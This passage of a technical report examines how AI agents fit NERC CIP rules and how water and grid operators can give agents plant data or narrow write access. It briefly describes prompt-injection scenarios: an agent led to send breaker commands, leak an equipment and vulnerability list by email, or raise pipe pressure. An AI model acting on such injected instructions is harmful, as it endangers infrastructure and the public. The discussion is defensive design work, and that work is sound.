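| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2 extends the monitoring |

NERC scheduled a webinar for 7 December 2026 on the revisions, including early adoption. Order No. 919 also replaces the process for companies whose equipment cannot meet a requirement. FERC directed NERC to set criteria and reporting rules for such cases.

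### A perimeter without a network edge

The current glossary defines an electronic security perimeter (ESP) as the logical border around a network to which BES Cyber Systems connect by a routable protocol. The new definition keeps this and adds "a logical boundary defined by one or more Electronic Access Points". An access point used to be a physical device's connection on the network border, but it may now also be a policy enforcement point, which is software that decides whether to allow a connection.

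NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022) explains the choice between the words "border" and "boundary." A border surrounds something, while a boundary is a line that traffic can cross, and that line may lie directly in front of one server or even one program. The document lists several valid forms: complete network isolation, a firewall at the network's edge, a short-lived boundary for each session, or a combination of these.

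Under the old definition, the transmission company would normally draw one ESP around the control centre's network. If the agent's server is on that network, the ESP does not stop it from reaching the other machines there. NERD CIP called this a "hard crunchy shell, soft gooey center". The new definition lets the company put a separate boundary around the SCADA server, with its own list of permitted connections. CIP-005-8 doesn't require this, because the drafters kept the single network border as a valid option. The finer boundaries matter most for identity-based security models.

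### Where an agent fits

IEC 62443 counts a running program as a user. The CIP glossary has no such category because it is built around devices and the people who use them, and it treats software as part of the device. To classify its agent, the company therefore has to look first at what the server running it can do.

ReliabilityFirst's *Remote Access* (2019), a column by its consultant Lew Folkerth, applies the 15-minute test to machines outside the perimeter. Folkerth argues that an operator's laptop that can open a session on a control centre console is itself a BES Cyber Asset and needs the full set of protections, because it can control the grid in real time. The column cites a 2013 FERC order that rejected a narrower reading of an earlier standard because that reading would "create a window" into the control network. Folkerth describes the column's views as non-binding, and the earlier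 standard never came into force. Still, Folkerth's reading fits the current definition well, because misuse of such a laptop could harm the grid within minutes.

An agent's server that can send breaker commands is likewise a BES Cyber Asset, even if the company put it on the business network and intends it only for storm repairs. The definition includes misuse, so commands that result from prompt injection also count.

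| What the agent can do | Where its server is | Likely status under CIP |
|---|---|---|
| Send breaker commands | Anywhere | BES Cyber Asset, rated with the systems it controls |
| Only read data | On the control centre's network, inside the ESP | Protected Cyber Asset, with the rating of the highest-rated system there |
| Only read data | Outside, with a connection into the ESP | Outside device whose connection needs a recorded reason |
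| Only read a copy of the data | Outside, with no connection into the ESP | Outside CIP-005 |

A Protected Cyber Asset is a device that shares a perimeter with a BES Cyber System and could give an intruder a way to reach it. The 2028 definition adds virtual machines that share a processor or memory with such a system. If a company runs an AI agent on the same physical hardware as a virtual SCADA server, the agent's virtual machine may need high-impact protection even if it only reads data. The company can avoid this by configuring the hardware so that the two machines don't share a processor or memory.

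Many agents depend on a model in a supplier's data centre, and they don't fit well anywhere in the table. If the model decides which breakers to open, the supplier's machines arguably meet the 15-minute test too. FERC's audit staff warned companies in May 2026 to understand the current limits of the CIP standards before they run high- or medium-impact systems in the cloud. A company may find it very hard to show an auditor that a supplier's data centre meets every CIP requirement. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) adds that the company remains responsible when a third party does the work, and that it may need documents from the supplier overnight during an audit.

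### Is an agent's session remote access?

The Intermediate System and multi-factor authentication rules apply only to Interactive Remote Access. The glossary defines this as access that a person initiates and excludes "system-to-system process communication". The approved revision keeps both parts of this definition.

Suppose an alarm prompts the agent to log in to a system inside the perimeter and read its settings. No person initiated the session, so it appears to be system-to-system traffic. The company must still permit the connection in its firewall and record the reason, but CIP-005 doesn't require the Intermediate System or second factor that an engineer logging in to read the same settings would need.

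The drafters explained the exclusion by noting that a batch process cannot read a code from a token and type it in, so requiring this of software would make no sense. That reasoning fits a program that copies a file every hour better than it fits an agent, which can operate a remote desktop, choose its next command from what it sees, and make the kinds of mistakes that made interactive sessions a concern. It is also unclear whether a session counts as interactive when an agent opens it to answer an engineer's question, because a person prompted the session but did not open the connection.

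Auditors may not accept the exclusion easily. They look at which protocols the firewall permits, and Folkerth points out that nobody can tell from the traffic what software is at the far end. Both people and programs use Secure Shell, a common protocol for remote commands. If a company allows it from any machine other than an Intermediate System, it has to show that nobody could use the connection interactively. Folkerth's list of such protocols includes remote desktop and HTTPS, which many agents' tools use. Ruling out interactive use would be hard for an agent with a general-purpose command line, and much easier for one that can only call a fixed function, such as "return the last hour of alarms".

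The gap is also narrower for agents that can change things. If the agent's server is a BES Cyber Asset, it must sit inside a new or existing ESP. The glossary also excludes sessions that start inside any of the company's own ESPs from Interactive Remote Access, so that control centre operators can reach substations without an Intermediate System. The exclusion would also cover an agent inside the control centre. Its protection would then depend on the controls around its server, and CIP-005 would not require the company to check the agent's identity with a second factor before it reached a substation.

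On paper, CIP-005 makes a supplier's agent easier to stop than the company's own. It requires the company to be able to find and disable suppliers' active sessions, expressly including system-to-system connections, but has no equivalent requirement for an agent that the company runs itself.

### Background checks for software

NERC's *CIP-004-8* (2024) uses personnel risk assessments, training, security awareness and access management to reduce the risk "from individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems". Only access management applies to an agent without much adjustment. At least once every 15 months, a company must check that all user accounts and their privileges are correct and necessary, according to the slides from the May 2026 meeting. If an agent has an account on the SCADA server, the reviewer would have to justify its privileges along with everyone else's.

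Background checks have no direct equivalent for AI agents. A check examines the past conduct of the same person who will do the work. An agent's conduct depends on its model, instructions and tools, and a supplier can replace the model overnight without changing the account. The closest substitute might be a set of tests that the company runs before giving the agent access and repeats after each change. These tests would fit better in CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, than in CIP-004, because CIP-010 already covers software changes.

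CIP-004 applies to the people around the agent. The revised standard extends its personnel requirements to those who administer shared hardware, as Morgan Lewis notes. Less obviously, the people who can give the agent instructions matter too. If the agent has write access and a planner without authorisation for the SCADA server can ask it to close a breaker, the planner in effect has access as well. A company that checked only the agent's account would miss this.

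### What monitoring would see

CIP-015 requires companies to monitor network activity inside the perimeter, which CIP-005's detection rule doesn't cover. FERC approved CIP-015-1 in June 2025 and directed NERC to extend it to access control systems outside the perimeter. NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) listed that extension, CIP-015-2, for adoption on 17 June 2026.

Monitoring of this kind could reveal that the agent's server contacted a substation for the first time or read ten times as much data as usual. It would be less useful for detecting a harmful command of an ordinary type. If the agent closes breakers after every storm, a command to close one onto a damaged line looks the same on the network as a correct one. The traffic doesn't show why the agent chose a command, so the company would need the agent's own logs to find out. Normal traffic would also be harder to define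 if the agent approached each task differently.

### Alrich's case against agents on the grid

In February 2026, the consultant Tom Alrich wrote in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that he had watched several well-known grid security specialists discuss how, not whether, to extend the CIP standards to AI. One idea, as he reports it, was to treat agents under CIP-004 like people who had passed the background check and the training, and then give them full electronic access.

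Alrich argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. In Alrich's view, the risk of any technology is acceptable only if users can assess it beforehand and the supplier can fix serious problems or at least warn of them, and a large language model meets neither condition. Alrich argues that nobody can read the model well enough to rule out that it will one day cut off a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist, and that a supplier that blocks one failure cannot be sure the same problem won't return in a slightly different form. Alrich contrasts this with older expert systems, whose if-then rules people can inspect.

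The argument about repairs is the stronger of the two. A supplier can often find the faulty line in ordinary software and show that the correction works, but with a language model it may have only a series of tests in which the failure did not recur.

The demand for "100% certainty" goes further than the standards. CIP-005-8 aims to "reduce the likelihood of misoperation", and CIP-004 aims to minimise risk. Neither requires certainty from human operators, whose reasoning an auditor cannot inspect either. A company can limit the agent's commands with a simple program that people can audit. If that program blocks any command to open a breaker that would cut off a hospital, the hospital's supply does not depend on whether anyone can audit the model. Alrich's examples give the ban limited support, because Google's AI supplied most of them and several concern chatbots that gave bad advice and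 had no control over equipment.

Refusing to rewrite CIP-004 would not keep agents out, either, because a ban would need a new rule. Alrich acknowledges that the standards contain nothing for or against AI. Programs already send commands on control networks, and a company could treat its agent as one more program on a BES Cyber Asset. The company would then have to protect the server, but the standards would not require it to test the agent's judgment.

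Alrich's second claim is that a model may advise an authorised person, that it then has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, and that none of the CIP requirements apply to it. The 15-minute claim holds if the model only displays text and the operator has the time and the data to check it. It is weaker if the operator approves a prepared command with one click, because the model's server then sends commands and could send a wrong one if misused. It could also be weaker if operators relied on the advice so heavily that they could no longer restore power safely without it. Losing the server might then harm the grid within 15 minutes, which is part of the test.

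The second part is too broad. CIP-011 protects BES Cyber System Information, which includes collections of network addresses and other details that could help an intruder. An AI adviser that reads line loads and weather forecasts may not need this information, but one that helps engineers review firewall rules would need it. Folkerth notes that a device that stores this information becomes a designated storage location, and the company must authorise access to it under CIP-004. An advisory server on the control centre's network would also be a Protected Cyber Asset, whatever its effect on the grid.

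The case for extending the standards is strongest on matters they don't yet address. A rule written for agents could require a separate identity for each agent, tests before access and after each change of model, and a way to cut off the company's own agents as well as a supplier's. *Regulatory intelligence, explained* (2026), by the software vendor PhronEdge, proposes something similar and matches nine CIP standards to equivalents for agents, although PhronEdge markets compliance tools and so has a commercial interest in such rules. None of this requires giving an agent full access because it has passed a version of the checks for people, which is the step Alrich objects to most.

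An extension could take a long time. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) traces the virtualisation project to directives that FERC issued in January 2016, and the resulting standards become mandatory in July 2028. When the equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services in its rule on those standards, FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding's scope.

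## Giving an agent data without giving it a way in

CIP-005 doesn't cover an agent that reads only a copy of the data and has no connection into the perimeter. Owners outside the grid sector have reason to want this arrangement too, because an agent that cannot reach the control network cannot send it a command, whether by mistake or through prompt injection. But most methods of fetching data also let some traffic back into the control network.

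### One reading's route to the agent

The fictional water utility described earlier keeps its pumps and reservoir in one zone (P) and its historian in another (O). A copy of the historian is in the DMZ (D), and the office computers are in the business zone (B). Suppose the utility's agent now only recommends a pump schedule, which an operator enters by hand. Since this version sends no commands, it can run in B, where the electricity prices arrive.

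A PLC reads the reservoir's water level from a sensor. Once a minute, the SCADA server in P collects the value, say 71%, and passes it to the historian in O. A program in O sends new records to the copy in D, also once a minute. The agent logs in to the copy and asks for the last 24 hours.

By then the newest reading may be two minutes old. If the reservoir holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town draws 120 an hour with the pumps off, the level drops by only 0.2 percentage points in two minutes. That hardly affects a schedule in hourly steps, but it is too long a delay for catching a pressure surge.

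### Push, one-way gateway and live query

In this example, the program in O opens the connection and pushes the plant's data out, so the firewall can refuse every connection that starts in D. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends this for all connections with an OT network because it leaves no open port for an intruder to find. The receiver still normally acknowledges the data it gets, so an intruder who controlled the copy could try to exploit a flaw in the sending program through a malformed reply.

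A one-way gateway's hardware can't carry replies, so a mistake in a firewall rule can't restore them. The receiver therefore can't ask for a lost record again, and the sender has to number or repeat its messages. The gateway protects only its own link. The utility's engineers still reach O through the jump host in D, and an intruder in D could try the same route. NCSC recommends switching such connections on only when someone needs them.

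A live query sends the agent's request into the control network. The agent gets current values and can follow up an odd pressure reading by requesting the motor current, which the copied data may not include. The system that answers the request is also a way into that network. A firewall that inspects commands could allow reads and block writes, but NCSC points out that it must first decrypt any encrypted traffic, which makes the firewall a valuable target.

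| Design | What the agent can see | Age of the data | Path back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward push | Records the owner chooses to send | Set by the sending interval, here up to two minutes | Replies on connections that the plant opened |
| One-way gateway | The same records, with possible gaps | The same | None through the gateway, but other links remain |
| Live query | Anything its account may read | Seconds | The query, plus any write function behind it |

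### What the two sets of guidance recommend

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push information out or pass it through a broker (an intermediary server), without "persistent inbound access". If the data continues to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps an audit record. Any new connection should go through the existing DMZ or jump host, so that an AI supplier does not get a separate entrance. The guidance does not forbid live queries, so a brokered session that closes after each use would still fit.

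CISA's table of AI uses by Purdue level, described earlier, is consistent with this approach, since most of its entries describe AI that analyses data or gives advice. Only the level 1 entry describes AI that acts on the process, such as a small model in a controller that balances loads. The table gives examples, not limits, but CISA advises elsewhere against active control without a person involved.

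CISA also gives a fictional example in which an owner wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner requires that data collection use no more than 80% of network bandwidth and that the system log every access. The goals are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk listed is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure seems at least as serious, and an owner who copied the template would have to add it.

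NCSC describes its eight principles as goals, not minimum requirements. The first is to write a business case before any design work. The utility's business case might look like this.

| NCSC's heading | The utility's entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Reservoir level, pump status and flow, once a minute |
| Business benefit | Pumping when electricity is cheap |
| Risk tolerance | Some poor advice is acceptable, commands from B are not |
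| Potential impacts | An intruder learns when the reservoir is low, or feeds the agent false levels |
| Introduced dependencies | None, as long as operators can still write the schedule themselves |
| Senior accountability | Head of operations |

The second principle is to limit exposure. NCSC recommends opening connections from the inside and keeping older industrial protocols such as Modbus within isolated parts of the OT network. For plant data, it recommends the route the reservoir reading took, a one-way transfer between the two historians, with business systems querying the copy over an encrypted, authenticated web interface. It also says that monitoring and analytics systems, which would include the utility's advisory agent, should have no direct control over OT equipment.

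The last principle is to have an isolation plan for cutting OT off from other networks during an attack while keeping it running. NCSC says the owner can disconnect the whole site, cut a single service, or cut everything except links that hardware restricts to one direction. The third option would suit the utility if ransomware hit its offices. The gateway could keep updating the copy in D while every other link was down, but the agent in B would probably be out of action, and the operators would have to schedule the pumps without it. NCSC advises testing such plans regularly.

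Typing the agent's schedule into P takes a few minutes a day, since the schedule changes only once a day. The utility could avoid the typing by installing a second gateway pointing inward, but NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" if software on the trusted side then has to process the untrusted content. A one-way device would still deliver a harmful file.

### Deployments that read or advise

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The American Public Power Association summarised the paper as describing a field full of research and new products. Less than two years later, a large grid operator was using agents daily.

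That operator is the California ISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported the start of the pilot in July 2025. Power companies ask the ISO for permission to take lines and generators out of service, and staff check each request. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the assistant draws on past requests, operating procedures and public price data. It flags anomalies and recommends next steps, and operators make the decisions.

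*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the system is now in production. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. One agent analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Others answer questions about procedures, with citations, or watch critical outages and raise alerts as conditions change. The agents work with planning records inside the outage management system, and neither account describes a tool for switching grid equipment. They can still affect the grid, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong report might approve two outages that together overload a line. Khuhro, an executive at the supplier, OATI, gives figures for speed but not for how often the agents miss a problem.

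Other control-room tools work closer to live data. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has built an assistant for SCADA alarms called SEA-IT, which Choi presents in *Control Room of the Future*. SEA-IT runs on a local model, so the alarms don't have to leave the site. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) cites the CIP standards' limits on cloud services as a reason to run its grid assistant locally. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives the grid operator's staff recommendations in real time.

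The agent layer in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) goes further by starting grid studies in the utility's own software and briefing the operators on the results. Starting a study is an action, though it changes no equipment. The owner would need to give the agent an account that can open the study modules but not the switching functions, which may be part of the same platform.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has connected agents to data from the gas turbines it monitors around the world. The agents can query measurements, asset data and event records for monitoring and predictive maintenance, according to *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries*, a conference listing from AVEVA, which supplies the company's historian software.

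### Connectors to historians and control software

Mitsubishi built its connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. An MCP server offers an AI model a list of tools, such as "read this measurement", and the model chooses which to call. Suppliers of industrial software are adopting the protocol quickly, but only some of their servers can write data as well as read it.

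WinCC OA, the SCADA product mentioned earlier, has a server that can change live values. ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* suggests that users ask their AI to "Set the setpoint for pump P-101 to 50%". Its minimal example setup includes the tool for changing live values, so an owner who wants read-only access has to remove it. The instructions warn about this prominently. WinCC OA lacks dual approval, so an owner who keeps the tool should not expect the product to require a second person's approval before the setpoint changes.

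Inductive Automation (2025) announced an MCP module for Ignition, another widely used platform, that would open measurements, databases and configuration to AI systems. The trial version described in Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* contains no tools, so engineers at each site write their own, and their scripts determine what the agent can access. The example configuration exposes every tool in a project, and engineers must take an extra step to expose fewer. About 80% of early users said they wanted agents to help build projects, for instance by writing scripts and screens, so reading plant data was not their main interest.

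Independent developers have been more cautious with Ignition. Socket's *ignition-mcp* lists a connector with 43 tools that is read-only until the owner enables writing, and nodeblue-ai's *ignition-mcp-server* also disables live writes by default. The second connector's example command logs in with the username "admin". If that account has administrator rights, only a setting in the connector stops the agent from writing. A read-only Ignition account would be safer, because it would still block writes if someone changed the setting or the connector had a flaw.

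Agents usually connect to data historians to read from them. Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* describes a community connector that offers only read tools for AVEVA's PI System. In *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, Afshari (2026) says AVEVA's own server will give models access to all PI data, context and events. Flow Software's *Historian MCP Server* documents a server built into the company's Timebase historian for reading and analysing measurements. The documentation's example connects over unencrypted HTTP, although the product also has an encrypted port. HighByte (2025) offers prepared data pipelines as tools, so the owner can decide in advance what each one returns.

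PyPI's *Modbus MCP Server* connects agents directly to Modbus devices, letting the agents operate equipment as well as read sensors. Modbus has no authentication, so only the server's own controls limit the agent.

Where an owner installs a connector matters more than its default. Even a faulty connector with write tools could corrupt only the historian copy if installed on that copy in D, but the same connector could stop the pumps if installed on the SCADA server in P.

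### What read-only access leaves unsolved

Plant data is sensitive even when nobody can use the connection to send a command. CISA separates engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, from short-lived measurements. Engineering data stays useful to an attacker for years. Measurements show patterns of activity, so an attacker with a month of reservoir levels could work out when a town has the least water in reserve. A model trained on measurements can also retain traces of them.

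Some read tools expose much more. Tenable offers an MCP server for its OT security product that lists a plant's equipment and known weaknesses. Its write functions are off by default, but an intruder would otherwise spend weeks compiling that list. If the same agent also reads outside email and can send messages, a prompt injection could make it send the list to an attacker without any traffic entering the control network.

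CISA advises owners to log the data that leaves through AI systems, to inspect prompts and outputs for sensitive data, and to settle by contract whether a supplier may train on their data. At the panel Khuhro describes, the research institute EPRI presented applications that keep operational data separate from the model and can run on site with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Running a model on site avoids sending the data to a supplier, but it doesn't stop an agent with an email account from leaking it.

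False or old data is harder to notice from outside the plant. Suppose the feed to D stops at six in the evening, when the reservoir is 80% full and the pumps are off. At nine, the newest value in the copy is still 80%, but the town has drawn 360 cubic metres and the real level is 62%. An agent that ignores the timestamp would recommend waiting for cheaper electricity. At the same panel, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data leads agents to invalid answers. The utility can use a simple program to block readings older than, say, ten minutes.

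A fresh but false reading needs a different check. NCSC recommends testing data against expected structures and values at the boundary, which would reject a level of 710% but accept a false 80%. The utility could compare the level with the flows in and out. If the pumps deliver 200 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 120, the level should rise by four percentage points an hour. If it stays flat for three hours, there is a leak, a faulty sensor or tampering with the data. An intruder who could falsify the level and both flows consistently would defeat this check. For such cases, CISA suggests training staff to confirm AI output by other means, including their own senses. Here, an operator could go and look at the reservoir.

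An agent with no network path back to the plant can still affect it through the operators. If they enter whatever the agent recommends, the agent controls the pumps in practice. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may overlook problems it misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. For AI systems that only advise, CISA recommends putting each suggestion through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

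Frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. Suppose the agent checks 40 pumps and motors every month, two of them fail in a year, and 1% of the checks on healthy machines raise a false alarm. The staff would get about five false alarms and two real ones that year, and might begin to ignore all seven. This is why CISA wants operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults.

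CISA would also like AI monitoring to appear on the operators' existing screens. If the agent is outside the control network, that would require a connection into it. The utility could instead put a separate screen in the control room, connected only to B, that shows the agent's schedule, the level reading it was based on, and the time of that reading. The operator would compare these with the live values on the SCADA screen before typing anything. For one week each quarter, the operators could write the schedule without the agent, which would keep them in practice and test part of the isolation plan.

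## Letting an agent change settings

So far, operators at the fictional water utility have typed the agent's advice into the control system themselves. Suppose the utility now lets the agent lower the pressure in the town's mains at night, when people use little water and high pressure mostly increases leaks. The agent needs write access, but the utility can keep that access narrow. The agent only proposes a change, and a fixed program separate from the agent checks the proposal against limits that engineers set in advance. A person or a rule approves the change, the existing controller carries it out, and the program reads back the result. If the agent stops working, the pump returns to its normal setting.

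### One pressure setpoint, step by step

The pump's PLC normally holds the outlet pressure at 5.0 bar. The agent runs in the plant operations zone (O), and the checking program runs in the pumping zone (P). The firewall between them lets the agent's server reach the checking program and nothing else in P, so the agent cannot send Modbus commands to the PLC.

The engineers work out the limits from the height of the town's homes and the state of its pipes. A column of water ten metres high exerts about one bar. The highest homes are 20 metres above the pump, which uses up 2 bar, and they need 1.5 bar at the tap. Friction in the pipes can take another 0.7 bar, so the setpoint must never go below 4.2 bar. The condition of the oldest pipes sets the upper limit at 5.5 bar. Sudden pressure changes can also crack pipes, so the program accepts steps of at most 0.2 bar, at least 15 minutes apart.

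At 11 pm the agent proposes a setpoint of 4.8 bar. Its message has fixed fields for the setpoint's name, the new value, the time of the reading the agent relied on, and an expiry time. The program rejects any message that contains anything else, including free text. At 2 am the agent proposes lowering the setpoint further, to 4.6 bar.

| Check | Illustrative limit | 11 pm, 5.0 to 4.8 bar | 2 am, 4.8 to 4.6 bar |
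|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | This pump's pressure setpoint only | Pass | Pass |
| Range | 4.2 to 5.5 bar | Pass | Pass |
| Rate of change | 0.2 bar per step, 15 minutes apart | Pass | Pass |
| Age of the reading | Under two minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Plant state | No reduction while flow exceeds 150 cubic metres an hour | Pass, flow is 60 | Fail, flow is 190 |

The engineers decided that a rule may approve any value between 4.6 and 5.2 bar, so no person reviews the 11 pm request. An operator has to confirm values outside that band but within the range. After the operator confirms, the program repeats all the checks, since the plant may have changed while the request was waiting.

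After the program writes 4.8 to the PLC, the PLC slows the motor through its ordinary control loop. The program reads the setpoint back to confirm that it arrived, then monitors the pressure sensor. If the pressure is not within 0.1 bar of the new value after three minutes, the program restores 5.0 and raises an alarm. It needs both readings because a PLC can hold the right setpoint while a pump fault keeps the pressure from reaching it.

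At the time of the 2 am request, the fire brigade has opened two hydrants, and lower pressure would weaken its hoses. The agent has no data on the fire, and high flow in the middle of the night looks like a burst pipe, where lower pressure would reduce the leak. The program has no data on the fire either, but the engineers wrote its flow rule for situations like this. It rejects the request, records it, and returns the setpoint to 5.0 bar.

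The agent also has to renew its setting every ten minutes. If it doesn't, because it has crashed or someone has cut the link between O and P, the program brings the pump back to 5.0 in the usual steps. The program has to be in P because it must act when the link is down. CISA recommends failsafes like this, which return a process to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends logs that record the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines.

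The range check would reject the request in the earlier example, where a contractor's report tells software to raise the pressure to nine bar. A more careful attacker could have the agent hold the pressure at 4.6 bar through every evening peak, and each request would pass unless the flow was too high. The limits don't detect such an attack, but they restrict what it can do. Before switching the agent on, the utility should ask whether it could tolerate the worst permitted value for as long as the rules allow. With ten pumps, the utility would also need limits on combinations, because ten settings that are each acceptable could together leave part of the town short of water.

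### NAMUR's verification of requests

The chemical industry has a general design for the same problem, the Open Architecture from NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation technology. It leaves the existing hierarchy of devices and control systems in place and adds a parallel route for newer applications, so it suits plants already in operation, according to NAMUR's *NE 175 is newly published*. Another NAMUR recommendation, NE 177, describes the gateway that lets data out. This gateway must not compromise the security of core process control, according to NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021).

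NE 178 covers how outside applications can request changes in the plant, a process NAMUR calls verification of request. An application submits a request, which servers check in a fixed order, rather than writing to the plant itself. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, worked from accounts of the draft and built a prototype around one water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve.

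| Step | What the servers establish | In the water-tank prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who sent the request and whether they may send it | A certificate gets the requester an access token |
| Verification | Whether it meets the owner's yes-or-no rules | The requester may ask only to open or close the inlet |
| Mapping | Which control point it refers to | "Close the inlet" becomes a change to one variable on one valve |
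| Acceptance | Whether the plant is ready | Automatic, because the task needs no staff on site |
| Mapping verification | Whether the change is needed and possible | The tank must be above the midpoint of its permitted levels |

If a request contains several changes and one is impossible, the servers reject them all. The servers time-stamp and store every request and reply. A sender who fails authentication gets no reply.

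Mapping is especially useful for an AI agent because the requester names an action and never learns the address behind it. An agent misled by a prompt injection therefore cannot ask for a valve that is missing from the owner's list. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes feedback that reports a request's status without revealing internal details of the plant. Still, anyone who knew the prototype's rule could infer from a rejection that the tank was probably less than half full.

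The prototype has two valves and one safety rule, so it demonstrates the sequence of checks but not their resistance to attack. Industrial implementation is still developing. PI, an organisation for industrial communication standards, issued a *Call for Experts* for a new working group with NAMUR and the German industry association ZVEI on verification of request. The steps also govern only one request at a time, so the utility would still need its own rule for returning the pump to normal when the agent fails.

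### AI controllers inside one zone

AI has controlled chemical plant equipment directly since 2022, though in a narrower form than the utility's agent. At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control loops ran most of the process, but they could not keep the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

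*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026) describes how the control-system maker Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials introduced FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the algorithm in it, and sent it back for more training whenever they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the algorithm controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

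From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had under manual control. That figure doesn't cover the whole plant's steam use. Over the following year the controller kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and engineers could use the same model after modifying the plant during a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

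These figures come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Still, four years of routine use is good evidence that the controller is stable. The steam saving is harder to judge because it is relative to the column's earlier manual operation rather than to a better conventional controller.

Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running a larger unit, which removes acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them in three phases through the plant's existing control system, so that its safety functions would still apply. In the initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power, and operators intervened much less often. The detailed evaluation was still under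 way.

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. Some owners may therefore get these functions through an ordinary upgrade. CISA advises owners to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched on or off, and to keep that decision with the operator.

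Yokogawa calls these controllers agents, but they do a much narrower job than the agents in the utility example. The ENEOS controller adjusts two valves to meet a fixed goal, and its control loop can stay inside one zone. It reads no documents, so a misleading maintenance report can't affect it, although a false sensor reading could. The utility's agent may read reports and prices from the business zone and adjust a pump in another zone. The years of operation at Yokkaichi are therefore little evidence of how a language model would behave when reading such material, though the utility could copy the way ENEOS introduced its controller.

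Some suppliers are giving language models a different kind of work. On 1 December, Emerson (2026) announced agents that help engineers with process simulations and planners with refinery schedules, under a user's direction. The agents' results affect the process only when a person or other software acts on them.

### An agent that restarts equipment

An agent that responds to intrusions usually needs write access to several zones, because an intruder passes through them on the way to a PLC. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained such an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Their software replica of an industrial network has two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks, on subnets that follow the Purdue model. The intruder starts with a foothold in the business network and tries to tamper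 with the tanks.

The agent uses reinforcement learning, not a language model. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, from which it estimates how far the intruder has got. It then chooses one of four actions: do nothing, restart one supervisory machine, restart one tank process, or restart everything in the supervisory and control subnets. A restart also changes the machine's password and network address, and the system sends the new ones to the machines that need them. In a real plant, the agent would need very broad rights on both sides of a boundary.

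Le and Stadler trained the agent to minimise a total penalty, measured in points. A tank under the intruder's control adds 10 points per 30-second period. Restarting a tank process adds 3 points and restarting a supervisory machine adds 2, so restarting everything adds 12. These penalties largely determine when the agent acts. The same is true of the simple rule that the researchers used as a comparison, which weighs the expected damage against the penalty for a restart. With a penalty of 3, the rule restarts a tank process once the probability of tampering passes 30%. If a restart would cut off a town's water, the engineers might set the penalty at 9, and the rule would wait until the probability passed 90%.

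The best version of the agent did almost as well as one that could see everything the intruder did, in 20 runs of 50 minutes against each of three types of attacker. It did worse on the replica than in the simpler simulation where it had trained. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that this version updates its estimates with a model of the attacker's behavior, and that a real defender would not have such a detailed model.

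The results suggest that traffic counts can be enough to time a restart on a small, familiar network. They don't show that a plant could safely hand over the decision, because Le and Stadler left operational safety for later work and did not test other networks or attack types. Their model also assumes that a restart takes effect immediately. Pogorelec suggests using only the estimated probability that an intruder has taken over each machine, and showing it on a console. The utility could also let the agent propose a restart. The utility's checking program would confirm that another pump was running and the reservoir was full enough, and an operator would then decide whether to restart.

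### The agencies' two limits

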